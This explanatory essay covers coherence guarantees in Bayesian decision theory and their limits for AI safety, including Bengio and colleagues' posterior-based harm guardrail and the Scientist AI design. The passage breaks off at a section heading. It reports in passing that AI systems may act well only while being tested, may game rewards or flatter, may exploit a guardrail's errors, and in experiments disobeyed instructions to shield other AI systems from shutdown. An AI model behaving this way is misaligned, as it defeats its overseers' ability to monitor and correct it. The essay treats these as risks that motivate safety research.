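# Why coherence guarantees on reasoning fall short of guarantees of good behavior

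## What a coherence guarantee proves and what it takes as given

In decision theory, an agent is anything that has beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Decision theorists call an agent coherent when its degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability, it revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. A coherence guarantee is a proof that an agent does all this, given the hypotheses it can consider, its starting probabilities and its objective.

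Such proofs attract researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Nobody can test a capable system in every situation it will face, but a theorem about how the system reasons would also hold in the untested situations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian reasoning to cap the probability that an action does harm, provided that the true theory of the world had some probability above zero at the start. Such conditions matter because a proof of coherence covers the steps from the inputs to the action and takes the inputs as given.

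### The parts of a coherent agent

A robot has to cross a river. It can take a bridge, which may be sound or weak, or a longer road that avoids the bridge. The robot has a sensor that tests a bridge and returns either pass or fail.

"Sound" and "weak" are the robot's hypotheses, and together they make up its *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the world to which it can assign probability. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before the sensor reading. Each hypothesis also carries a prediction about the reading: a sound bridge will nearly always pass, a weak one perhaps less often. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence the robot actually observes is the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into a *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis in the light of the evidence:

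$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(e \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $e$ is the evidence. The numerator multiplies how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand by how well it predicted the evidence. The denominator sums this product over every hypothesis in the class, so that the posteriors sum to 1.

Evidence therefore matters only to the extent that the hypotheses assign it different probabilities. If sound and weak bridges passed equally often, a pass would not change the robot's probabilities. And a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, whatever the sensor shows. For this reason, proofs about what a Bayesian agent will learn usually assume *realizability*, which means that the true process is in the hypothesis class and has a prior above zero. This assumption can fail because, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points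 out, no agent can consider every possible environment.

The remaining ingredient is an *objective*, by which the agent ranks its choices. Usually this is a utility function $U(a,h)$, a number for the result of taking action $a$ when hypothesis $h$ is true. The agent weights these numbers by its posterior,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid e)\,U(a,h)$$

and takes the action with the largest total. "Utility" means value by the agent's own lights, whatever those happen to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is frank about how little this asks. It describes the theory as "a minimal account of rationality", and leaves aside what an agent ought to want and what it would be sensible to believe.

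### What goes wrong with incoherent beliefs

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms is about betting. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, who gave the word "coherent" its technical meaning, developed it in 1937.

Suppose an agent is 75% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 30% confident that it will not. These add up to 105%, which breaks the axioms. The argument assumes that an agent with confidence $q$ in a claim will accept $100q$ dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. So this agent will buy a ticket on rain for 75 dollars and a ticket on no rain for 30, spending 105 dollars in all. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 5 dollars whether or not it rains, even though each purchase looked fair. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses these figures.)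 Such a set of bets is traditionally called a Dutch book. If the two confidences had added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead and kept the difference.

The general theorem is that for any betting odds that break the axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If the odds obey the axioms, no such set exists, given some restrictions on which bets count. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the idea to learning by arguing that an agent should update by conditioning on its evidence, as Bayes' rule requires.

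A Dutch book argument shows that a well-placed opponent could inflict a sure loss on an incoherent agent, which is weaker than showing that incoherent agents do badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses, the agent loses nothing unless somebody offers the bets and the agent takes them. It can decline to gamble, and a bookmaker could even take the other side of every bet and hand the agent a sure gain.

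For safety, a more important limit is that the Dutch book test checks only whether beliefs fit one another, not whether they match the world. Suppose 5% of bridges are weak but the robot puts the figure at 0.1%. Its beliefs about the next bridge, 0.999 for sound and 0.001 for weak, add up to 1, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Yet it will pay $99.90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next bridge is sound, when such tickets return only $95 on average. The robot gains ten cents on each sound bridge and loses $99.90 on each weak one. No single ticket is certain to lose money, but the robot can go broke buying them while its beliefs remain coherent.

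Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as a Principle of Indifference that spreads probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is reason not to. The axioms and the updating rule alone do not ensure that an agent learns from experience in the ordinary sense. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, an agent with a coherent prior may become more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on the prior.

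### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

The money pump is similar to the Dutch book but concerns preferences instead of beliefs. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If this person has an apple, they will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back. They end up with the fruit they started with and less money.

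Representation theorems go further, and recover a whole utility function from a pattern of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic one in 1944, for lotteries with known odds. They required an agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two options;
- transitivity: there are no circles like the one with the fruit;
- continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one;
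- independence: when two lotteries share a component, that component makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its preferences maximize the expected value of some utility function. The utilities are derived from the agent's preferences over gambles. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

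Real choices seldom come with known odds. In 1954, Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for example, assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather. He proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, given some probability function over states and some utility function over outcomes. The preferences fix a single probability function, and they fix the utility function except for the choice of zero and unit. Choices can therefore reveal beliefs. If an agent can stake the same prize on a coin landing heads or tails, and it strictly prefers heads, it must think heads more likely.

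Savage adds a link between belief and action to the Dutch book argument. He derives probabilities, utilities and the rule for combining them from one set of conditions on preferences. These conditions concern only how preferences fit together, so an agent that barely cares whether a bridge collapses can satisfy them as well as one that dreads it. On some views, utility functions can be chosen so freely that any behavior counts as coherent.

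Writers on AI safety have often cited coherence theorems as proof that any agent that does not maximize expected utility can be exploited. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited results and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both start from axioms and do not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve it, but they constrain only beliefs. Money pump arguments are meant to extend the result to preferences, but they rest on substantive premises that an agent might not satisfy. If Thornley is right, we cannot infer that a system is coherent just because it is very capable, and a coherence guarantee has to come from a proof about that particular system.

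The probabilities and utilities that Savage's theorem extracts need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede this, but lean toward the view that the two are the same, as the best explanation. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) goes further, arguing that such theorems can neither characterize degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rules of rationality.

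### Coherence on a real computer

No actual machine can be fully coherent, either. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true statement of arithmetic follows logically from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation.

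*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a standard that a computer can meet. It treats an agent's probabilities as market prices for shares that each pay one dollar if a given mathematical statement is true. An agent meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits at those prices. This weakens the Dutch book test by counting only opponents with realistic computing power. The paper gives an algorithm that provably meets the standard and whose beliefs become fully coherent in the limit of infinite time.

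Logical induction offers one of the clearest examples of a coherence guarantee, but the guarantee covers only beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm wastes resources, that its good properties arrive only in the long run, and that it does not make decisions. Anyone who wanted it to act would have to supply an objective.

### The robot at the bridge

With the machinery in place, the robot's choice takes two lines of arithmetic. Let 5% of bridges be weak. The sensor passes 99% of sound bridges and, being a poor sensor, 90% of weak ones. Crossing a sound bridge is worth +1, crossing a weak one −100, and the detour 0. The sensor has just passed the bridge. Then

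$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.045}{0.9855} \approx 0.0457$$

$$EU(\text{cross}) \approx 0.9543 \times 1 + 0.0457 \times (-100) \approx -3.61$$

The robot takes the detour. The pass lowered its probability that the bridge is weak only from 5% to 4.6%, and with these stakes it would cross only if that probability were below 1 in 101, or about 1%.

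Now change one input at a time and keep the updating and the choice rule exact.

| Input changed | Posterior of "weak" | Value of crossing, by the robot's own inputs | Choice | Value of that choice, by the right inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | −3.61 | Detour | 0 |
| Likelihood: sensor passes 10% of weak bridges | 0.005 | +0.47 | Cross | −3.61 |
| Prior: 0.001 of bridges are weak | 0.0009 | +0.91 | Cross | −3.61 |
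| Objective: a collapse counts as −1 | 0.046 | +0.91 | Cross | −3.61 |

The value +0.91 appears twice by coincidence. Three robots cross, and about 46 in every 1,000 of the bridges they cross in this situation will collapse. All three robots are coherent, and an auditor who checked their reasoning line by line would find no mistake.

Smaller errors than those in the table can also make the robot cross. With everything else right, it crosses if it puts the sensor's pass rate for weak bridges below about 19%, or its prior for a weak bridge below about 1.1%, or the penalty for a collapse below about 21. For example, it would cross if a designer typed −20 instead of −100 for a collapse.

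The three mistakes respond differently to evidence. Suppose the bridge *fails* the sensor's test. The robot with the wrong idea of its sensor now rates the bridge as probably weak and turns back. The robot with the wrong prior also turns back, but only barely, because it values crossing at about −0.001. The robot with the wrong objective correctly calculates that the chance of a weak bridge has risen to 34%, but it values crossing at +0.31 and drives on. Better data about bridges could in time correct a bad prior, provided it is not zero. No amount of such data will correct the last robot's underestimate of how bad a collapse is, because its posterior was already right.

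Wrong inputs can also make a robot too cautious. One that followed the Principle of Indifference and started at even odds would need 49 independent passes in a row before it crossed anything, so it would be safe but more or less useless for getting across rivers.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use two terms to describe the difference between the cautious robot and the other three. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. *Validation* is checking that the specification and its assumptions fit the world and what people want. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual mnemonic, from 1984, that verification checks whether one is building the product right and validation checks whether one is building the right product. In NASA's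 *Systems Engineering Handbook*, verification produces evidence that the product meets every "shall" in the requirements document, while validation tests the product in its intended environment, with its intended users where possible. The handbook also describes systems that pass verification and then fail validation, with consequences ranging from rework to cancellation of the project.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) apply the distinction to AI in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They write that a verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A verified agent can still turn out badly because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt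 as possible, which leads it to repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. We can't verify that the requirement itself is "beneficial" or "desirable", because those terms have no independent formal definition to check it against.

For the robot at the bridge, the theorem would be that if bridges and sensors behave as the robot's model assumes, then its choice maximizes its expected objective. This holds for every robot in the table. The wrong prior and the wrong likelihood make φ false, and when a collapse is valued at −1, the fault is in ψ. Finding these faults takes evidence from outside the proof: records of how many such bridges turn out to be weak, trials of the sensor on bridges that engineers already know to be weak, and the views of the people on the bridge about how bad a collapse would be. Each kind of evidence is far harder to get for an AI system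 operating in the world than for a bridge.

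## The case for bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior

Bengio and colleagues start from a committee that has to decide whether an action is safe. Each member has a theory of how the world works, all the theories fit the available data equally well, and one of them is correct. They start here because the committee can be safe without finding out which theory that is. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. Averaging gives about 6%, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate, the true chance of harm cannot exceed it, because the correct member's estimate is one of the ten.

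A committee that admitted every conceivable theory would never approve anything, since for any action, some theory predicts disaster. Theories differ in plausibility, so the committee can ignore some of them, but it needs a rule for doing so that almost never discards the correct one. Bengio and colleagues give such a rule, using the posterior to measure plausibility, and prove how rarely it discards the correct theory.

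### Checking each action before it happens

They intend the rule for a *guardrail*, a program that checks an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that the action does harm in the current context, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold $C$. Tests before release can't cover everything. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, also warns against relying on them because an AI system that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends.

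A *theory* here is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. It also assigns a probability to harm, a yes-or-no variable, given an action and its context. The proofs assume that the guardrail has the exact posterior over a finite or countable class of theories, which is the "oracle" in the paper's title, and that this class includes the true theory (realizability).

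Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to later work, but they let the posterior cover different readings of it. Two theories can therefore match on every physical fact and differ on whether the outcome counts as harm.

### When observations are independent

In the easiest case, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, as when engineers inspect randomly chosen bridges. If the theories all make different predictions, the posterior on the true theory converges to 1 with probability 1. This follows from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob.

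The speed depends on how different the theories are. Suppose that 5% of bridges are weak, as the true theory says, and a rival theory puts the figure at 0.1%. With each inspection, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the truth grows on average by the KL divergence, a measure of how badly the rival predicts data drawn from the true distribution:

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.148$$

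After 100 inspections the odds have typically moved by a factor of $e^{14.8}$, or more than two million, which is how data can correct a bad prior.

To bound the probability of harm from a proposed action, we can multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it assigns to that action, and select the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. From then on, the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

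The result holds only "from some point on". The proof establishes that this point exists but not when it comes, and there is no way to tell whether a guardrail has passed it. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

### When actions change what the agent sees

Without independence, the posterior on the true theory need not converge to 1, but Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result that is enough to bound harm. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that this posterior always stays at or above a twentieth of the prior.

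The proof tracks $W_t$, which is 1 divided by the posterior on the truth at time $t$. When the truth looks less plausible, $W$ goes up. Write $w_j$ for the current posterior of theory $j$ and $P_j(z)$ for the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, with a star for the true theory. Averaging over what the true theory will actually produce,

$$E[W_{t+1}] = \sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w_* P_*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_*}\sum_j w_j \sum_z P_j(z) = \frac{1}{w_*} = W_t$$

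The factor $P_*(z)$ cancels, leaving probabilities that add up to 1. So $W$ does not rise on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

We can check this with the robot at the bridge. Suppose the bridge really is weak. The robot's prior for "weak" is 5%, so $W$ starts at 20. The sensor passes a weak bridge 90% of the time, which lowers the posterior to 4.6% and raises $W$ to 21.9. The other 10% of the time, the sensor fails the bridge, which raises the posterior to 34% and lowers $W$ to 2.9. Although a pass misleads the robot, the average value of $W$ after a reading is $0.9 \times 21.9 + 0.1 \times 2.9 = 20$, the same as before.

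Bengio and colleagues explain the last step by treating $W$ as the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, a person could make money on average by buying at the start and selling at twenty times the price. So the chance of such a rise is at most 1 in 20. $W$ rises twentyfold exactly when the posterior on the truth falls to a twentieth of its prior.

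No better general bound is possible, as an example with two theories shows. They disagree only about the first observation, which is a 1 with probability 5% under the true theory and with certainty under the other. Both then predict fair coin flips. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, there is a 5% chance that the first observation is a 1 and the true theory's posterior falls to 0.000505. It then stays there forever, because both theories assign the same probabilities to every later flip.

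### The most pessimistic theory in a credible set

These results show how far down the list of theories a guardrail has to check. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already introduced a suitable cutoff for a different problem, teaching a program to imitate a human demonstrator. The cutoff uses a ranking of the theories from most to least probable and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the *credible set* if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more theories, but always a finite number.

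Here is an invented example with four theories about one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | In the set at α = 0.1 | In the set at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| **Highest estimate in the set** | | | **0.01** | **0.90** |

Averaging over all four theories, weighted by their posteriors, gives a harm probability of about 0.023. If D is true, both the average and the cutoff of 0.1 let through an action that will almost certainly do harm.

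The main theorem says which cutoff is low enough. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{theories in the set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

at every time and for every action. The proof takes a line. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the posterior on the truth stays at or above $\delta$ times its prior, which is above $\alpha$, so the truth never leaves the set and the maximum always includes its estimate.

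One strength of the bound is that it holds for every action at once. An agent could search for an action whose danger the guardrail underestimates, but none exists as long as the posterior is exact and the truth is in the set.

Harm can still occur in two ways. The truth may drop out of the set, with probability at most $\delta$, or a permitted action may cause harm, with probability at most $C$ each time. The probability of harm over $T$ actions is therefore at most $\delta + TC$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 0.001$, this bound reaches 15% after a hundred actions, so an agent that acts millions of times needs a far stricter threshold.

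### The price of a small prior

The theorem sets a price for every unit of doubt about the truth. With $\delta = 0.05$:

| Prior on the true theory | α must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻³² |
| 0 | No α works |

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests writing hypotheses as computer programs and giving a program of length $L$ bits a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, so that simpler explanations start with more probability. This prior makes powers of two the natural unit here. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. Any useful theory of the world will be much longer, and every additional bit halves the permitted $\alpha$.

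As $\alpha$ shrinks, the guardrail has more theories to search. If the leading theories are about equally plausible, the credible set can hold up to $1/\alpha$ of them, which is 2,000 in the first row of the table and 21 million in the second.

An agent with a tiny $\alpha$ can still act mostly on its own. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant at a travel agency that learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients by imitating an employee. It has about half a million candidate models of the employee. It makes each recommendation with the lowest probability that any model in its credible set assigns to it, and asks the employee with the remaining probability. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The models in this example make quite different predictions, so the data soon rule out the wrong ones. The general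 theorem is much less encouraging, because its limit on how often the imitator asks for help grows with the fourth power of 1 over the prior.

Someone also has to choose $\alpha$, which requires knowing roughly what prior the true theory has without knowing which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on this. They suggest training on the demonstrator's actions first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which helps if most of the wrong models soon make a mistake.

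### Is the true theory in the class?

Critics worry about the last row of the table. If the true theory has a prior of zero, it cannot be in the credible set, and the highest estimate in the set may be unrelated to the real danger.

Bengio and colleagues themselves show how badly a posterior can behave in this case. A coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 flips, a surplus of 20 heads or tails is ordinary, and it makes the agent more than 3,000 to 1 confident in one of the two false theories. If the flipping never stops, the agent swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other infinitely often.

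The best reply is to make the class enormous. Programs can represent any computable process, and Bengio argues that a class of programs with no limits on size or form will include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could put together. He adds that known human theories would have short descriptions, since a program could point to a scientific paper instead of spelling out its contents, so they would start with a fairly high prior. The guardrail would then take into account any known human theory that fits the data and predicts harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, likewise argue that realizability becomes an innocuous assumption when the class contains, roughly, every world-model that a computer could approximate.

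This reply is a fairly strong answer to the charge that designers will forget something, but it has two weak points. First, a larger class means a smaller prior for each theory and a posterior that nobody can compute exactly, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge intractability as a drawback of their approach. Second, "the best explanation a human could conceive" may be only approximately right, whereas the theorem is about the process that actually generates the data. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it, and they write that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also accept that a posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior.

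The worst-case rule relies on the same assumption when researchers apply it to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that restart services or change databases. The verifier allows an action only if it looks safe under every candidate graph, and the proof assumes that the true graph is among the candidates. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026), an agent acts only if every graph it has kept predicts a benefit. When the agent knows the size of the benefit under each graph, it can do harm only if it has discarded the true graph.

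Both bounds limit the probability that a system acts and does harm, not the probability that it does harm when it acts. If the first probability is at most 5%, a system that acts in only 6% of cases could do harm in five out of six of the cases where it acts.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulation where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The simulation is a *bandit*, which in machine learning means a slot machine with several arms that give different rewards. It has ten arms, each with ten features that the agent can see are on or off. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are worth a point. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on and worth a point, and each pull adds random noise.

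The simulation draws one of 1,024 possible hidden lists at random for each episode, and the agent starts with equal probability on all of them. The agent favors arms with high expected reward.

The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the average reward expected of the best arm. An arm whose average reward equals the limit triggers an explosion on half of its pulls, so the arms with the highest average rewards are the most dangerous. They chose this setup to imitate conflicts between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

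They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails, all of which block an arm when their estimate of its harm probability exceeds $C$:

- one that cheats by using the true hidden list;
- one that averages over the posterior;
- one that uses the most pessimistic theory in the credible set, for various values of $\alpha$;
- one based on the result for independent data, although the data here are not independent.

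In the version that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, the agent almost never dies under the cheating guardrail when $C$ is small enough. At $C = 0.1$ it dies often even under this guardrail, since an agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would die in about 93% of episodes. The averaging guardrail also prevents deaths at small $C$ but often fails to at larger values, and the agent generally earns less reward under it than under the cheating guardrail.

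The credible-set guardrail depends heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is near 1, the guardrail uses little more than the single most probable theory, blocks few arms, and lets the agent die often. The agent gets more reward this way up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ it dies so early that its rewards start to fall. When $\alpha$ is near 0, the guardrail blocks almost everything, so deaths and rewards are both low, and raising $C$ does not help much. At values in between, it performs slightly better or slightly worse than plain averaging. The guardrail for independent data is about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

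The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. In a separate run without blocking, when $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires. But this result came from the safer arms. For arms that exploded half the time, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate, which is the error a guardrail is meant to prevent.

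The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as claimed and that caution reduces reward. It does not test misspecification, because the true list is always one of the 1,024 that the agent considers, the simulation draws it from the agent's own prior, and the agent's model correctly specifies how rewards arise and what causes an explosion.

This setup also favors the averaging guardrail. When the truth is drawn from the agent's prior, averaged probabilities are correct in the long run, so about one in ten of the pulls that the agent rates at 10% will explode. Pessimism is useful when the truth had a low prior probability, which seldom happens in an experiment with a perfect prior. A fairer trial would draw the hidden list from a different distribution than the agent expects, and a harder one would use a reward rule that no list can express.

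### From an oracle to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, the first of which is overcaution. Some simple theories fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm. For example, a theory might agree with the truth about every bridge so far but add that the robot's thousandth crossing will be fatal. Until that crossing, the theory predicts the same observations as the truth, so if the addition takes $k$ bits, its probability under Bengio's prior stays at $2^{-k}$ times that of the truth.

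Suppose the true theory is 20 bits long and has nearly all of the posterior. The guardrail needs an $\alpha$ of about $2^{-24}$, so the doomsday theory stays in the credible set if its addition fits into roughly 24 bits. The guardrail then blocks the thousandth crossing, and the robot never makes the observation that would refute the doomsday theory. A longer true theory makes this worse because it requires a smaller $\alpha$, which allows doomsday theories with longer additions to stay in the credible set.

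One solution is to let the agent ask a human for help. Cohen and Hutter give their pessimistic agent a mentor, who takes over when the agent's worst-case estimate looks poor compared with what the mentor might achieve. If the mentor crosses the bridge safely, the doomsday theory is ruled out. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. Their agent uses a somewhat different set of theories, which again has to include the true environment. The mentor also has to be trustworthy even on the thousandth crossing.

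Three of the other problems are about computation. For any realistic class of theories, the guardrail needs an efficient way to estimate the posterior and an efficient way to search it for the most alarming theory before each action. Complete theories of the world would also be too large to handle, so the guardrail would need bounds that work with partial ones, similar to the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. Bengio hopes to train neural networks to do most of this. He points out that with more computing power, even without more data, their estimates could approach the exact posterior, which would make the guardrail safer.

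Another problem is turning an ordinary-language description of harm into a variable with probabilities. The last problem is that a trained network makes mistakes, and an agent might learn to find them, since the protection against a searching agent holds only for the exact posterior.

Some of these mistakes are worse than others. Bengio is not very worried about a network that assigns too much probability to some wrong theories, because this mostly makes it overcautious. Slightly inaccurate probabilities are also manageable, since engineers can measure the errors and widen the safety margin. He worries most about a network that assigns almost no probability to a plausible theory. Sampling from the network will not reveal the omission, because the missing theory will almost never appear in the samples. This affects the guardrail in the same way as a prior of zero for that theory, even if the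 specified prior was fine.

His remedy is to search beyond the network's own guesses and make sure the network has considered at least every theory in the scientific literature. It could then miss only theories that humans have also missed.

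## The case for safety through an honest, disinterested predictor

A safety margin can absorb most of a guardrail network's mistakes if they are scattered. It would be worse if the network consistently underestimated harm in just those cases that lead to some particular outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the right kind of training makes such a network extremely unlikely.

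An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposed this design under the name Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents that plan and act by themselves. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is now developing it.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio traced the danger to the way companies train today's models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, which may pass on human drives such as self-preservation. Then they reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter or to game the reward. As evidence that imitation matters, he pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Reward doesn't obviously explain this behavior, but imitation could, since people protect their own kind. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was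 more worried about how much effort companies put into deliberately making models pursue goals.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goals and means to act. They want a system that is highly intelligent but has few means to act and no goals of its own.

### Rewriting the data

LawZero would train on roughly the same text as other developers, but would first rewrite it. It would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a *communication act*, a record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. If a contractor claims in a brochure that a bridge is sound, the dataset would record only that the contractor's brochure made this claim.

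The central component, the *Predictor*, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. During training it has to explain the communication acts. A companion network, the *Explainer*, generates possible explanations in ordinary language, which must always include the claim itself. For the brochure, the Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to "the bridge is sound", and perhaps also to "the contractor wanted to sell the bridge". In Bengio's example, the claim that the Earth is flat need not become probable however many people make it, because the existence of a group with false beliefs explains their statements and also fits everything else we know about the planet.

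After training, users can ask the Predictor whether the bridge is sound, rather than what a person would write about it. The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, which is determined by the prior and a fixed dataset of $n$ records. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to $P_n$ without changing $P_n$ itself.

This scheme depends on the network learning to use "the bridge is sound" to mean that the bridge is sound. In history or psychology, where nearly all the data are claims, a network might instead learn something like "reputable sources agree that the bridge is sound". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning, because whatever meaning it learns has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and many unrelated sources at once. They label this an assumption and suggest testing it, for example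 by checking whether the Predictor's answers change when someone paraphrases the question.

### Checking answers before release

Ordinary code called the *Scaffold* surrounds the Predictor and controls what is released. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm with and without the release. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing the number, so the Scaffold withholds it from the user.

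The formal rule withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\log(p/(1-p))$ where $p$ is the probability of harm, by a set amount or more. This makes the rule strict about rare disasters, because raising the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 9%. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would be wrong if the answer were a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

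### Training without a stake in the outcome

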